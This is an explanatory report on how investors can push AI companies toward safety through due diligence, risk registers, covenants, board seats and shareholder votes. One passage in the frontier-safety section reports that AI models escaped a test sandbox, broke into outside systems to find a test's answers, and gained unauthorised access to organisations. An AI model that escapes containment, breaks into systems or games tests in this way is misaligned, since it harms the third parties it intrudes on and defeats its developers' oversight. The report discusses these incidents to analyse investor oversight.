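# Investor due diligence as a way to make AI companies safer

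## Who funds AI companies and what investors can demand

Investor due diligence is the checks an investor makes on a company before investing, and sometimes afterwards. Traditionally, the investor reads the accounts and contracts, looks for lawsuits and assesses the people in charge. Some investors and non-profits now want these checks to cover the safety of a company's AI systems, including how the company tests its models, who can stop a release and what happens after an accident. The idea is that a company that needs capital will take more care over safety if its funding depends on it. How well this can work depends on who provides the money and what they can ask for in return.

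### From pension fund to AI developer

Much of the money comes from asset owners, such as pension funds, insurers, endowments and sovereign wealth funds. Most of them commit money to a venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young private companies, instead of picking start-ups themselves. The fund's manager, called the general partner, chooses the investments. The asset owners are the fund's limited partners, and the companies it holds stakes in are its portfolio companies.

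The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), a joint project with the research institute of the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments, recommends that asset owners set expectations for their managers, that managers apply them when choosing and talking to companies, and that company boards oversee the result. The weak point is information, because a limited partner learns only what the general partner chooses to share, as Angelo Calvello, a pension trustee and columnist for Institutional Investor, points out. He believes that almost no one asks general partners whether they considered safety at all.

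Large technology companies can invest directly in AI companies, as Google and Amazon have done with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Investors' position changes again when a company lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The sale had already raised a record $81.3 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares under their option, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its own listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

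A listed company has to publish its accounts and its main risks. Its ordinary shareholders can sell their shares on any trading day and normally vote at an annual meeting. But someone who buys a share on the exchange pays its previous owner, so declining to buy can reduce the company's funding only indirectly, through a lower share price.

Public shareholders' votes may not decide much either. The preliminary October version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes four classes of share besides the ordinary Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares with no vote. The public therefore has no say over most board seats, and on everything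 else the founders can outvote everyone else combined. This means other shareholders cannot force the company to be more cautious or less cautious. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

### How much money, and how few companies

AI companies raised $258.7 billion of the world's $427.1 billion in venture capital in 2025, or 61%, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Deals above $1 billion made up roughly half of the AI total. The data company Crunchbase, which counts differently, put the AI total at $202.3 billion, close to half of all venture funding. TechRound reported that, by Crunchbase's figures, five companies (OpenAI, Scale AI, Anthropic, Project Prometheus and xAI) raised $84 billion, about a fifth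 of global venture capital.

Start-ups raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Crunchbase data reported in Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of that, or 43%. In the United States, rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of venture dollars over the same period, according to PitchBook data reported in Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026). Funding slowed in the third quarter and became slightly less concentrated. AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion total, and a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they accounted for only about a third of all funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

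The size of these rounds matters as much as their number to an investor with views on safety. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. A fund that put $100 million into that round would have supplied 0.15% of the money and received about 0.01% of the company. At many young start-ups, the same $100 million would make the fund the dominant owner.

### What each investor holds

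An investor can influence an AI company in seven ways: refusing to invest, negotiating contract terms, securing rights to information, taking a board seat, voting, engagement (continuing talks with the company about how it is run) and selling its stake. How useful each one is depends on the investor's place in the funding chain.

| Lever | Asset owner investing through a fund | Venture fund in a private company | Shareholder in a listed company |
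|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Can decline to back the fund manager; usually has no say over single deals | Can decline the round | Can decline to buy, but the company seldom loses cash |
| Contract terms | Can negotiate with the fund manager, not the company | Can negotiate with the company directly | Usually none of its own |
| Information | Reports from the fund manager | Whatever the contract grants | Public filings, the same for everyone |
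| Board seat | None | Common for a leading early investor | Rare |
| Votes | None at the company | Depends on the share class and contract | One per ordinary share, unless founders hold special shares |
| Engagement | With the fund manager | With founders and the board | With management and the board |
| Sale | Slow, often at a discount | Difficult until a buyer or a listing comes along | Any trading day |

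An investor usually has the most leverage over a private company just before it invests, when the company still wants its money. The investor can ask for test results and a covenant (a promise in the contract whose breach gives the investor a remedy), and can walk away if it gets neither. After investing, it holds a minority stake that it may be unable to sell for years, and the founders can refuse its requests unless the contract entitles it to what it asks for or it controls the board.

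An investor that pays in instalments, however, keeps some leverage until the last one. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A leading AI developer has therefore accepted conditions on future funding, though these conditions concern revenue. The same exhibits restrict an investor, by capping Amazon's stake at 12%. A company that expects to raise another round also has a reason to keep its current investors happy, because new investors will ask them for their opinion of it.

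Refusing to invest gives investors leverage only when the company cannot easily replace their money, which sometimes happens even to the most valuable AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI was looking for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December, EconoTimes reported, it had lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Investors' hesitation lowered the price, but this does not show that they could have won a different kind of concession, such as a change in how OpenAI tests its models.

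Early investors have a further advantage. Winterberg, Manley and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible Investing in Tech and Venture Capital*, a Harvard study, argued that a company's business model and culture often take shape in its first years, when venture firms are both its first investors and members of its board. But at this stage there is little to inspect. *Building and Backing AI Startups Responsibly Across Africa*, a guide from the pan-African venture fund Ventures Platform, accepts that a very young team may have almost no data from real use, and asks it instead to name the likely failures and explain how it plans to test for them. The guide also warns that a check before investing shows the company at only one moment. For riskier companies, it recommends discussing AI performance and incidents at later board meetings, which is easier to arrange for an investor with a board seat.

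### Responsible AI and frontier safety

Investors use "AI safety" in their documents for two different concerns. The first, responsible AI, means practices for deployed systems, mainly on bias, privacy, explanation and accountability. For example, a lender's model that turns down applicants from one ethnic group is a responsible AI problem. The second, frontier safety, means practices intended to keep the most capable models from causing severe harm or escaping their developers' control.

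Calvello illustrates the second with two incidents from July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, two OpenAI models got out of a restricted environment, exploited an unpatched flaw to reach the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a configuration error during similar testing. Two of the three had not noticed. An audit for bias or a review of the privacy policy would have found neither problem, because both problems arose from what the models did during testing, before any customer was involved.

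Most investor frameworks deal with responsible AI. According to Calvello, bias and privacy have working groups and stewardship programmes, while frontier safety has almost nothing. The World Economic Forum's playbook fits this pattern. It defines responsible AI broadly, including safety and security, but its table of example risks lists privacy violations, discrimination, false output, copyright and security threats, and the closest it comes to a catastrophic risk is malicious use. The table has no entry for a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

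This emphasis is reasonable because most companies in a venture portfolio do not train frontier models. Ventures Platform expects most African start-ups to build on models from global providers, and for them the useful questions are about data, wrong answers and what happens when the provider changes the model. A framework that suits these companies may still miss the main danger at a frontier developer in the same portfolio. Given where the money has gone, that developer could account for most of the portfolio's value.

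### Why an investor might care

The most ordinary reason for investors to care about AI risks is that the company itself can lose money. The World Economic Forum's playbook cites Zillow, a property company that lost about $881 million on its house-flipping business in 2021 when its pricing models failed to adjust to a cooling market, and the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Fines under the European Union's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The playbook also repeats favorable figures from consultancies, including Bain's finding that companies with a comprehensive approach to responsible AI earn twice as much profit from their AI work. That comparison cannot show that the safety work produced the profit, because well-run companies are probably better at both.

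The risk of losing money gives a venture fund less reason to demand safety than it might seem. The fund can lose no more than it invested, and it expects many of its companies to fail, relying on one very large success to cover the losses. Winterberg and colleagues put the share of ventures that fail within two years at around 70%. A small chance of a ruinous lawsuit may therefore hardly affect the fund's decision to invest. If an accident did more damage than the company is worth, other people would bear the difference.

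Harm that an AI company does to the wider economy can also hurt the investors who back the fund that owns it. One such backer might be a large pension fund, which owns a slice of nearly everything, including banks, utilities and government debt. Suppose 1% of the pension fund's money is in an AI developer and the other 99% is elsewhere. If the developer cuts corners and gains 20% in value, the whole portfolio gains 0.2%, but a fall of just over 0.2% in everything else wipes that out. The manager of the fund that holds the developer has a different incentive, because its pay depends on the companies in that fund and not on its clients' other investments. The pension fund therefore has the best financial reason to worry about severe harm, but it is also the investor furthest from the company.

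Calvello goes further and says that asset owners may have a legal duty to ask. Trustees and others who manage money for beneficiaries owe them a fiduciary duty, which includes acting prudently. Calvello argues that prudence covers the risks a careful investor should have known to ask about, as well as those a company discloses. Asset owners already demand covenants and audited accounts from credit managers, and stress tests from funds that trade by computer model. In Calvello's view, frontier risk is now foreseeable and material, so an asset owner that never asks about it may be in breach. Calvello's proposed questions are modest: what the controls are, who outside the company can verify them, how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, and whether anyone has authority to halt deployment and has ever used it.

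This is a columnist's reading of the law, and Calvello cites no court that has adopted it. The same fiduciary duty can also be read to forbid what safety advocates want, because a trustee may not spend other people's pensions on good causes. If a fund insists on a safety covenant, loses its place in the funding round and the company then triples in value, the pensioners are poorer than they would have been and may say that the trustee gave up their return to benefit the public.

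Investors have little reason not to ask an AI developer about safety, since asking a few questions takes little effort and the answers might reveal an ordinary financial risk. Refusing to invest is much harder to justify when the answers are bad but the investment still looks profitable. A pension fund could argue that refusing protects its other holdings. But if another investor takes its place and the developer carries on as before, the fund has given up the gain and still faces the harm. The case for a duty to ask is therefore fairly good, but a duty to refuse would need evidence that the risk outweighs the expected return, or that refusing changes what the company does.

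As early as 2020, Winterberg and colleagues complained that venture investors had no standard tools for judging privacy, cybersecurity or ethical AI. The first detailed proposals specifically for AI companies came in 2023, when the US non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs, the Canadian venture firm Radical Ventures and Norway's sovereign wealth fund each published one.

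## Checking an AI company's safety before investing

The simplest way to check a start-up is to compare it with a list of what a careful company would have in place. Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) published such a list in November 2023 for companies too young to have a safety team. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, founded RIL, a non-profit, with two former executives of the payments company Stripe.

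### Responsible Innovation Labs' five commitments

The list has five commitments, and a longer how-to guide, the Responsible AI Protocol, explains how to carry them out. Sherry, in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, describes them roughly as follows:

1. **Get the whole company to agree.** RIL suggests a regular meeting where people from every part of the business discuss how it uses AI.
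2. **Forecast risks and benefits.** This covers a model's reliability, security, bias and data, and whether it fits the company's values.
3. **Audit and test.** The company watches for errors, keeps people involved in decisions and limits uses it did not intend.
4. **Be open about the technology.** RIL suggests a public statement of the risks, and a model card for each new version. A model card is a short document on how a model is used and what safety tests its developer ran.
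5. **Keep improving.** The company repeats the forecasts and tests as its product changes.

An investor can turn most of this into requests for documents, such as the latest model card, the test results and a list of known failures. In *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024), a note to clients, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told start-ups to expect such requests from investors who had signed the commitments. The firm also expected these investors to look for red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its flaws. This was a forecast, made three months after the commitments were launched, and the firm gave no examples of investors who had done this.

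According to Sherry, investors who sign must consider the protocol during due diligence and encourage their portfolio companies to adopt it. An investor could find that a start-up ignores the entire protocol and still invest without breaking this commitment.

The promise may once have been stronger. Six weeks before the launch, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use* (Confino, 2023) reported that signatories would disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and make the resulting improvements. But a week before that report, *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (Axios, 2023) had described a softer version, in which venture firms would "consider" certain commitments. So it is hard to tell whether RIL weakened the text or Confino made it sound stricter than it was.

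The US Commerce Department played a small part, giving RIL feedback on its priorities and sending Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to the launch in San Francisco. Confino wrote that the government would enter into a voluntary agreement with the venture firms, but the department confirmed only that it had given feedback. A senior official told Axios that the commitments could be a step toward regulation, while some of the investors hoped to prevent regulation. Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing* noted that the pledge had no clear enforcement mechanism. RIL's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders and investors would hold each other to it, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023).

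Reports of how many signed differ because some count only investors and others count all signatories. Thirty-five investors and more than 15 other companies signed at launch in November. By February 2024 Lowenstein Sandler put the total at more than 100, including venture funds and "others in the technology industry", so that figure is more fairly compared with the launch total of about 50. It is unclear how many of the 100 were investors.

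RIL was still operating in March 2025, when the Ford Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs, Inc* grant gave it $500,000 in general support until December 2026. The Startups and Society Initiative, a group for founders, handed its mission over to RIL and invited its members to an RIL summit planned for September 2025. By 2026 RIL's work had moved towards coaching founders, and there is little public sign of activity that year. RIL does not appear to have published any account of whether or how the signatories acted on their commitments.

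Responsible Innovation Labs' own pre-launch overview, *Responsible AI Coalition*, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsing the effort. But the five commitments all concern responsible AI, and none deals specifically with dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

### Radical Ventures' risk register

Investors need more than a list of good practices to decide which gap matters most. Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that invests only in AI and also signed RIL's commitments, tries to solve this with a scoring framework called Responsible AI for Startups. The firm spent about six months turning its existing habits into the framework, which it released on 31 October 2023. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, provided technical advice.

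The framework is a risk register, a table that lists threats and scores each by likelihood and size of harm. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, who both worked at Radical, divides the threats into three areas: social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance and technical risk. Hemmadi (2023), in *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors*, gives an example of each. A product might hurt people when customers use it in unintended ways, the company might violate privacy or liability rules, or there might be little real-world proof that the product works.

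After scoring a threat, the investor considers how the company could reduce it. Morris and Rosenberg point out that this can change the investment, because the company may need extra money for the necessary tools and processes.

Radical's published description gives no numerical scale. The invented example below scores likelihood and magnitude from 1 to 5, a common scale in risk registers, and multiplies the two scores. In the example, a start-up's model reads the notes and vital signs of patients arriving at a hospital and ranks the patients by urgency.

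| Threat | Likelihood | Magnitude | Score | Score after a successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks an emergency as routine | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| The company breaches medical rules | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| A faulty update misranks patients in every hospital at once | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The missed emergencies come first, so the investor asks for a clinical trial. For six months the model ranks patients in the background while nurses decide as usual, and doctors then compare the two rankings. If the trial goes well, the likelihood drops from 3 to 2 and the score from 15 to 10. (A good trial might also please the regulator, but the table leaves that out.)

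Suppose the trial costs $2 million. The start-up had planned to raise $8 million by selling 20% of the company, at a valuation of $32 million before the new money. It now needs $10 million from the investor and, at the same valuation, has to sell about 24%, which leaves the founders with a smaller share.

However, the trial by itself makes no patient safer. The likelihood falls only if the model turns out to be better than the investor feared, or if the engineers fix the problems the doctors find. The 10 in the last column is therefore still a forecast when the investor invests.

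A bigger problem is that the faulty update stays at the bottom of the table, although it could be the worst of the three threats. Suppose a likelihood of 3 means a 30% chance in a given year, and the missed emergencies would kill two people. Suppose a likelihood of 1 means a 1% chance, and the faulty update would kill 200. Expected deaths are then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 a year from missed emergencies and 0.01 × 200 = 2 a year from the update. The update gets a third of the score despite causing more than three times as many expected deaths.

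This happens because the magnitude scale stops at 5, so two deaths and 200 deaths get the same number. The likelihood scale also shrinks a thirtyfold difference to a threefold one. That raises the catastrophe's relative score, but not by enough to make up for the hundredfold difference in deaths that the magnitude scale leaves out. The distortion gets worse if an investor scores magnitude by its own losses, because any accident that bankrupts the company costs the fund the same amount, however many people it kills.

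One fix is to set a separate limit on severity, so that any threat with a magnitude of 5 needs a written answer, however unlikely it is. The OECD's due diligence guidance for companies that develop or use AI similarly includes risk-tolerance thresholds that can trigger a closer look. It also suggests a short questionnaire for every AI system, with in-depth checks only for those that show signs of high risk, which would suit a small fund with many deals to review. A toolkit from the CDDO, a digital office of the UK government, requires its users to compare severity and likelihood with a risk appetite set for the whole organisation. A venture fund could do the same by writing down, before it looks at any deal, which harms it will not finance.

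Radical chose not to set thresholds for other funds. Morris and Rosenberg want the register to guide an investment committee's discussion and record its reasoning, not to serve as a checklist. A good argument for this is that if one partner gives missed emergencies a likelihood of 2 and another gives them a 4, the disagreement is probably more useful than the average. But the people scoring the risks usually also want to do the deal. As Hemmadi reports, users judge for themselves both how severe a hazard is and how well the proposed remedy would work, so an enthusiastic partner can improve a bad score by being optimistic about either.

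Radical told Hemmadi that it had turned down certain start-ups over AI safety risks. The article gives no names or numbers, but this is still better evidence than a signed pledge, because it means the checks sometimes affected a decision. It does not show that any company changed its product as a result. Aaron Rosenberg, a partner at Radical, also considers how founders react to the discussion and prefers those who welcome it. Andre Rojas of the Vector Institute expected start-ups to use the tool more than investors would, and predicted that venture firms would write their own versions "just for a branding exercise".

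### What the 2025 toolkit adds

The triage start-up probably did not train its own model. It may rent one from a large provider, in which case some of its risk lies in a company the investor is not examining. If the provider replaces the model, the product could miss a larger share of emergencies even though no one at the start-up changed anything.

A toolkit released in December 2025 covers this kind of dependence more fully. Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investment in venture capital, developed it with ImpactVC, a similar network for impact investors, and the non-profit Project Liberty Institute. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes the toolkit's questions, which vary with a company's sector and stage and fit into the checks a fund already makes. They cover governance, technical weaknesses, who controls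 the data, how much the company relies on particular models and suppliers, and how hard it would be to leave them.

An investor in the triage company might ask whether its contract lets it stay on an older version of the model, how long it would take to switch providers, and whether it would have to repeat the clinical trial after switching. If every change of model requires a new trial, the $2 million is a recurring cost that the investor should budget for.

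Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) tells investors to use the tool to work out which questions matter and where to dig deeper, rather than send it to founders as a form. Radical wanted something similar from its register. The wrap-up also calls the tool a first version and asks for feedback. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) calls it the first practical framework designed specifically for venture investing. That seems generous, since Radical had released a spreadsheet for the same purpose two years earlier. The tool's advance is in its subject matter, especially lock-in and control over data.

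The toolkit includes a primer on how AI works, which Reframe advertises as containing "no superintelligence talk". Leaving that out is sensible for a fund looking at hospital software, but it suggests that the toolkit does little to address the concerns of someone about to invest in a frontier developer.

### Checking a frontier developer

The best starting point for checking a company that trains the most capable models is the set of questions Calvello proposed in Institutional Investor in the summer of 2026. Calvello wrote them for asset owners to ask their fund managers, but a fund could ask the developer the same questions.

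The developers in the July 2026 test incidents missed the problem at first, so a fund that relies on a developer's own reports, without outside verification, may learn late that a control has failed. Perhaps the most useful question is whether anyone has ever used their authority to halt deployment, because a halting procedure is easy to write, but an investor can ask about the date, decision-maker and cost of an actual halt. The remaining questions are about who is accountable if a system harms a third party, what the fund could lose, and whether the company follows any preparedness framework, even one written by someone else.

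Calvello is pessimistic about the answers available today. There is no equivalent of an audited financial statement for how a model behaves under stress, but outsiders have some evidence.

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%, so a developer cannot easily argue that a higher score is impossible.

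Most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, so an investor should read the previous version as well as the current one.

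A low grade is a good reason for an investor to ask a developer about a specific gap, but it is weak evidence that one developer is more dangerous than another. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. They checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was, and some of the scoring is subjective. They also work at SaferAI, whose founder, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the standard they measured the companies against.

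Cohere's last place is awkward for Radical, which had already backed Cohere when Radical released its register. The ranking does not show that Radical's checks failed, because Radical may have judged Cohere's actual products to be low-risk, and an early-stage register was never meant to grade a policy on catastrophic harm. It does show that a fund can take responsible AI seriously and still own a stake in a developer whose published frontier safety commitments are thin.

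Under California's SB-53, a large frontier developer can now be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the law gives an investor's lawyers an ordinary reason to ask whether the company follows its framework.

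Securities filings are another source of information, and companies have strong legal reasons not to mislead investors in them. But private developers usually don't publish a prospectus or annual report, and even a listed developer can describe a risk without revealing how well its controls work.

A fund negotiating to invest in a private developer could ask to see internal test results, or to send in an outside reviewer, under a confidentiality agreement. The developer may well refuse, particularly if the fund also owns shares in a rival. The two sides might more easily agree on narrow questions for the reviewer to answer, such as whether any control failed in the past year and whether the company noticed before the reviewer did.

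## Contract terms, engagement and votes after investing

A start-up can answer every due diligence question honestly and still drop its safety tests soon after receiving the investment. An investor who wants the tests to continue needs a contract that requires them. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange usually has no such contract and can only talk to the company, vote or sell.

### Promises in private deals

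Suppose the start-up whose model ranks hospital patients by urgency tells an investor that it retests its product whenever its provider changes the underlying model. The investor could try to hold the start-up to that answer with a covenant, an information right, a board seat or a side letter (a separate agreement with one investor).

| Instrument | What the company agrees to | What the investor can do if the company breaks the agreement |
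|---|---|---|
| Covenant | Test every new version before hospitals use it | Demand a fix, then sue or use any other remedy in the contract, such as withholding the next instalment |
| Information right | Send the investor the test results | Go to court to get the results, but not stop the release |
| Board seat | Let the investor choose a director | Enforce the right to the seat; the director can object to an untested release but needs other directors' votes to stop it |
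| Side letter | Whatever this investor negotiated for itself | Depends on the promise, which other investors usually can't enforce |

A director also owes duties to the company as a whole, so the investor can't simply tell its director how to vote. Asset owners can use side letters too. A pension fund's side letter with its fund manager could require the manager to ask AI developers about their safety controls, though the fund's remedy would be against the manager, not the developer.

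Business Law Today's *Draft Model Clauses for Responsible Investing* shows in detail how a covenant could work. An American Bar Association task force and a contracting project at Rutgers University released the clauses for comment in early 2025. They cover human rights and the environment, but an investor could adapt them to AI. Before the investment, the company writes a plan for finding and preventing harm, and the investor accepts it in writing. The company then has to follow the plan and report any harm to the investor within seven days of learning of it. If it fails to do either, the investor sends written notice and the company has an agreed period to correct the failure. After that, the investor can fix the problem at the company's expense, sue or end the agreement.

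Suppose the provider replaces its model on 1 March and the start-up puts the new version into hospitals untested. Under an adapted clause, the start-up would have to tell the investor by 8 March and might then get 30 days to run the tests. During that time the untested model could still be ranking patients, so the investor would also want the contract to require the start-up to go back to the old version.

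The stronger remedies may be less useful than they look. By the time of the breach, the start-up has probably spent the money, so ending the agreement may not recover it. Suing the company also lowers the value of the investor's stake in it. If the start-up gained customers by skipping the tests, the investor may struggle to prove a loss. A covenant is therefore probably most useful when the investor still has an instalment to withhold.

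The drafters worry that one-sided promises give a company a reason to hide problems, so their clauses require the investor to help, for example with training or extra money. The clauses also reduce the compensation the investor can claim if it contributed to the breach. This could matter in an AI deal if the investor had pushed for an early release.

Some venture investors have said they may put AI safety terms into contracts. Paladin Capital Group, a US cybersecurity investor, published *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* with 20 other investors, including the NATO Innovation Fund. The document asks signatories to ensure that companies test their AI models robustly, protect against misuse and look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities". That is closer to frontier safety than anything in Responsible Innovation Labs' five commitments.

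The Paladin commitments apply only to new investments in which the signatory is the lead investor, which usually negotiates the round's terms. They mainly describe what signatories will check in due diligence. Contract terms and board oversight may follow "where appropriate", and any contract term should let the company choose its own method. Signatories promise only their best efforts. A signatory could therefore meet the commitments without putting a safety covenant in any contract.

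Investment contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know whether any AI company has accepted a safety condition. The conditions on Google's funding for Anthropic did become public, but they concern revenue.

### Norway's sovereign wealth fund

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has made the best-documented attempt to influence AI companies through ordinary listed shares. The fund is worth $2.2 trillion and owns about 1.5% of all listed stocks, across some 7,200 companies, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*. It is often one of a company's larger shareholders but still holds only a small minority of the shares.

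In August 2023 the fund published its view of responsible AI, written by its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, its governance chief, Carine Smith Ihenacho, and their governance team. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho hold the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI, and want the board to have enough expertise for the risks the company runs. They want companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to give trusted outsiders such as auditors enough information to check them. They also want companies to assess what would happen if a system failed, add controls where the harm could be particularly severe, and have their systems and risk processes independently verified and regularly audited.

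Most of this concerns responsible AI, but the points on severe harm and outside verification would also apply to a frontier developer. The view has no thresholds, so a developer could agree with all of it and still decide for itself which risks are severe and what the extra controls should be.

The fund published this as a view, which has a lower status than its formal expectations of companies. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Expectation documents* lists eight subjects, including climate change, human rights and children's rights, but still did not include AI in mid-2026. This may matter because the fund scores companies on how well they report on its expectations, and uses the scores to decide which companies to talk to and how to vote.

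A year after publishing the view, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail, that "a lot of competence building needs to be done at board level". She said directors should be able to say what their AI policy is, whether the company is high or low risk, and where customers encounter its AI. By then the fund had shared its view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings and was paying special attention to healthcare and the big technology companies. Smith Ihenacho did not name any company that had fallen short.

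It is difficult to tell how much the fund has discussed AI with companies since then. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, reported 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025. Its table of governance and sustainability topics lists 422 meetings on climate change, 369 on human capital and 16 on data privacy, but has no row for AI. The 319 meetings on "other governance topics" probably included some discussions of AI.

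The fund has tried to measure whether its engagement with companies on climate works. It studied 59 companies that it had pressed to adopt net zero targets and found that 17%, or about ten, had set science-based ones, a higher share than among similar companies it had not engaged. The fund did not pick the companies at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that engagement caused the difference. The 2025 report has no similar test for AI.

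Since 2025, the fund has used language models to search public information about every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. Its examples of what the searches look for are links to forced labour, corruption and fraud, not unsafe AI. A person reviews the findings before the fund acts, and in several cases it sold the shares before the wider market reacted. According to TradeArabia, the team that monitors these risks has used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024, which makes the fund a customer of the industry it wants to influence.

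In 2025 the fund sold or declined to buy shares in 58 companies because of such risks. It does not list AI as a reason, although 15 cases fall under "other". A separate power to exclude companies on ethical grounds has been suspended since November 2025 while the government reviews the rules. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an expert committee recommended giving Norway's central bank more responsibility for following up on companies.

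The fund's clearest public action on AI was a vote in June 2026 on a shareholder proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Investors led by Zevin Asset Management wanted Alphabet to report on gaps in how it handles the data of users and cloud customers, because they worried that governments could use Google's cloud and AI for surveillance and targeting. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that the fund would support the proposal against management's advice. The coalition led by Zevin managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, roughly 0.05% of the company. The proposal got 6% of the vote.

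This was unusual for the fund, which votes with the board on 94% of resolutions and is wary of proposals that impose rigid demands. It backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE (2026). Fewer such proposals reached a vote, but the share it supported also fell, from about 34% to 23%. The fund blamed the decline on the quality of the proposals.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

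A shareholder proposal usually asks for a report or a change in how the board works. Even a majority vote usually doesn't bind the company, but a large minority can embarrass a board into acting.

The table lists the main recent AI-related proposals at four large technology companies. The results come from Microsoft, the investor network PRI, Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), and a data company's analysis of the official count, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

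| Company | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Report on its data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Report on how well its human rights checks work, including for misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Report on how it oversees the data used for AI | 13.4% (2025) |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) |
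| Alphabet | Independent human rights assessment of its AI-driven advertising | 14.3% (2025) |
| Alphabet | Report on how it oversees the data used for AI | 12.3% (2025), 12.2% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Report on gaps in its handling of user and cloud customer data | 6.0% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% (2026) |
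| Meta | Report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |

All of these proposals failed. Microsoft's shareholders had already rejected three proposals on AI risks in December 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. Apple has also received AI proposals.

Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The latest drop seems to come mostly from a different mix of proposals, because the three in the table that came back in 2026 got almost the same support as the year before. Some of the 2026 proposals were very unpopular, such as a request that Alphabet report on water use and AI, which got 1.5%.

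Investors also disliked proposals that told a board how to organise itself. Glass Lewis suggests that they were reluctant to override directors without a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that audit committees may already have too much to do.

These votes were about data, human rights, misinformation and the environment. None of Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals in 2026 or Microsoft's six in 2025 was specifically about how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities or who can stop a release. The low support is therefore weak evidence of how investors would vote on frontier safety.

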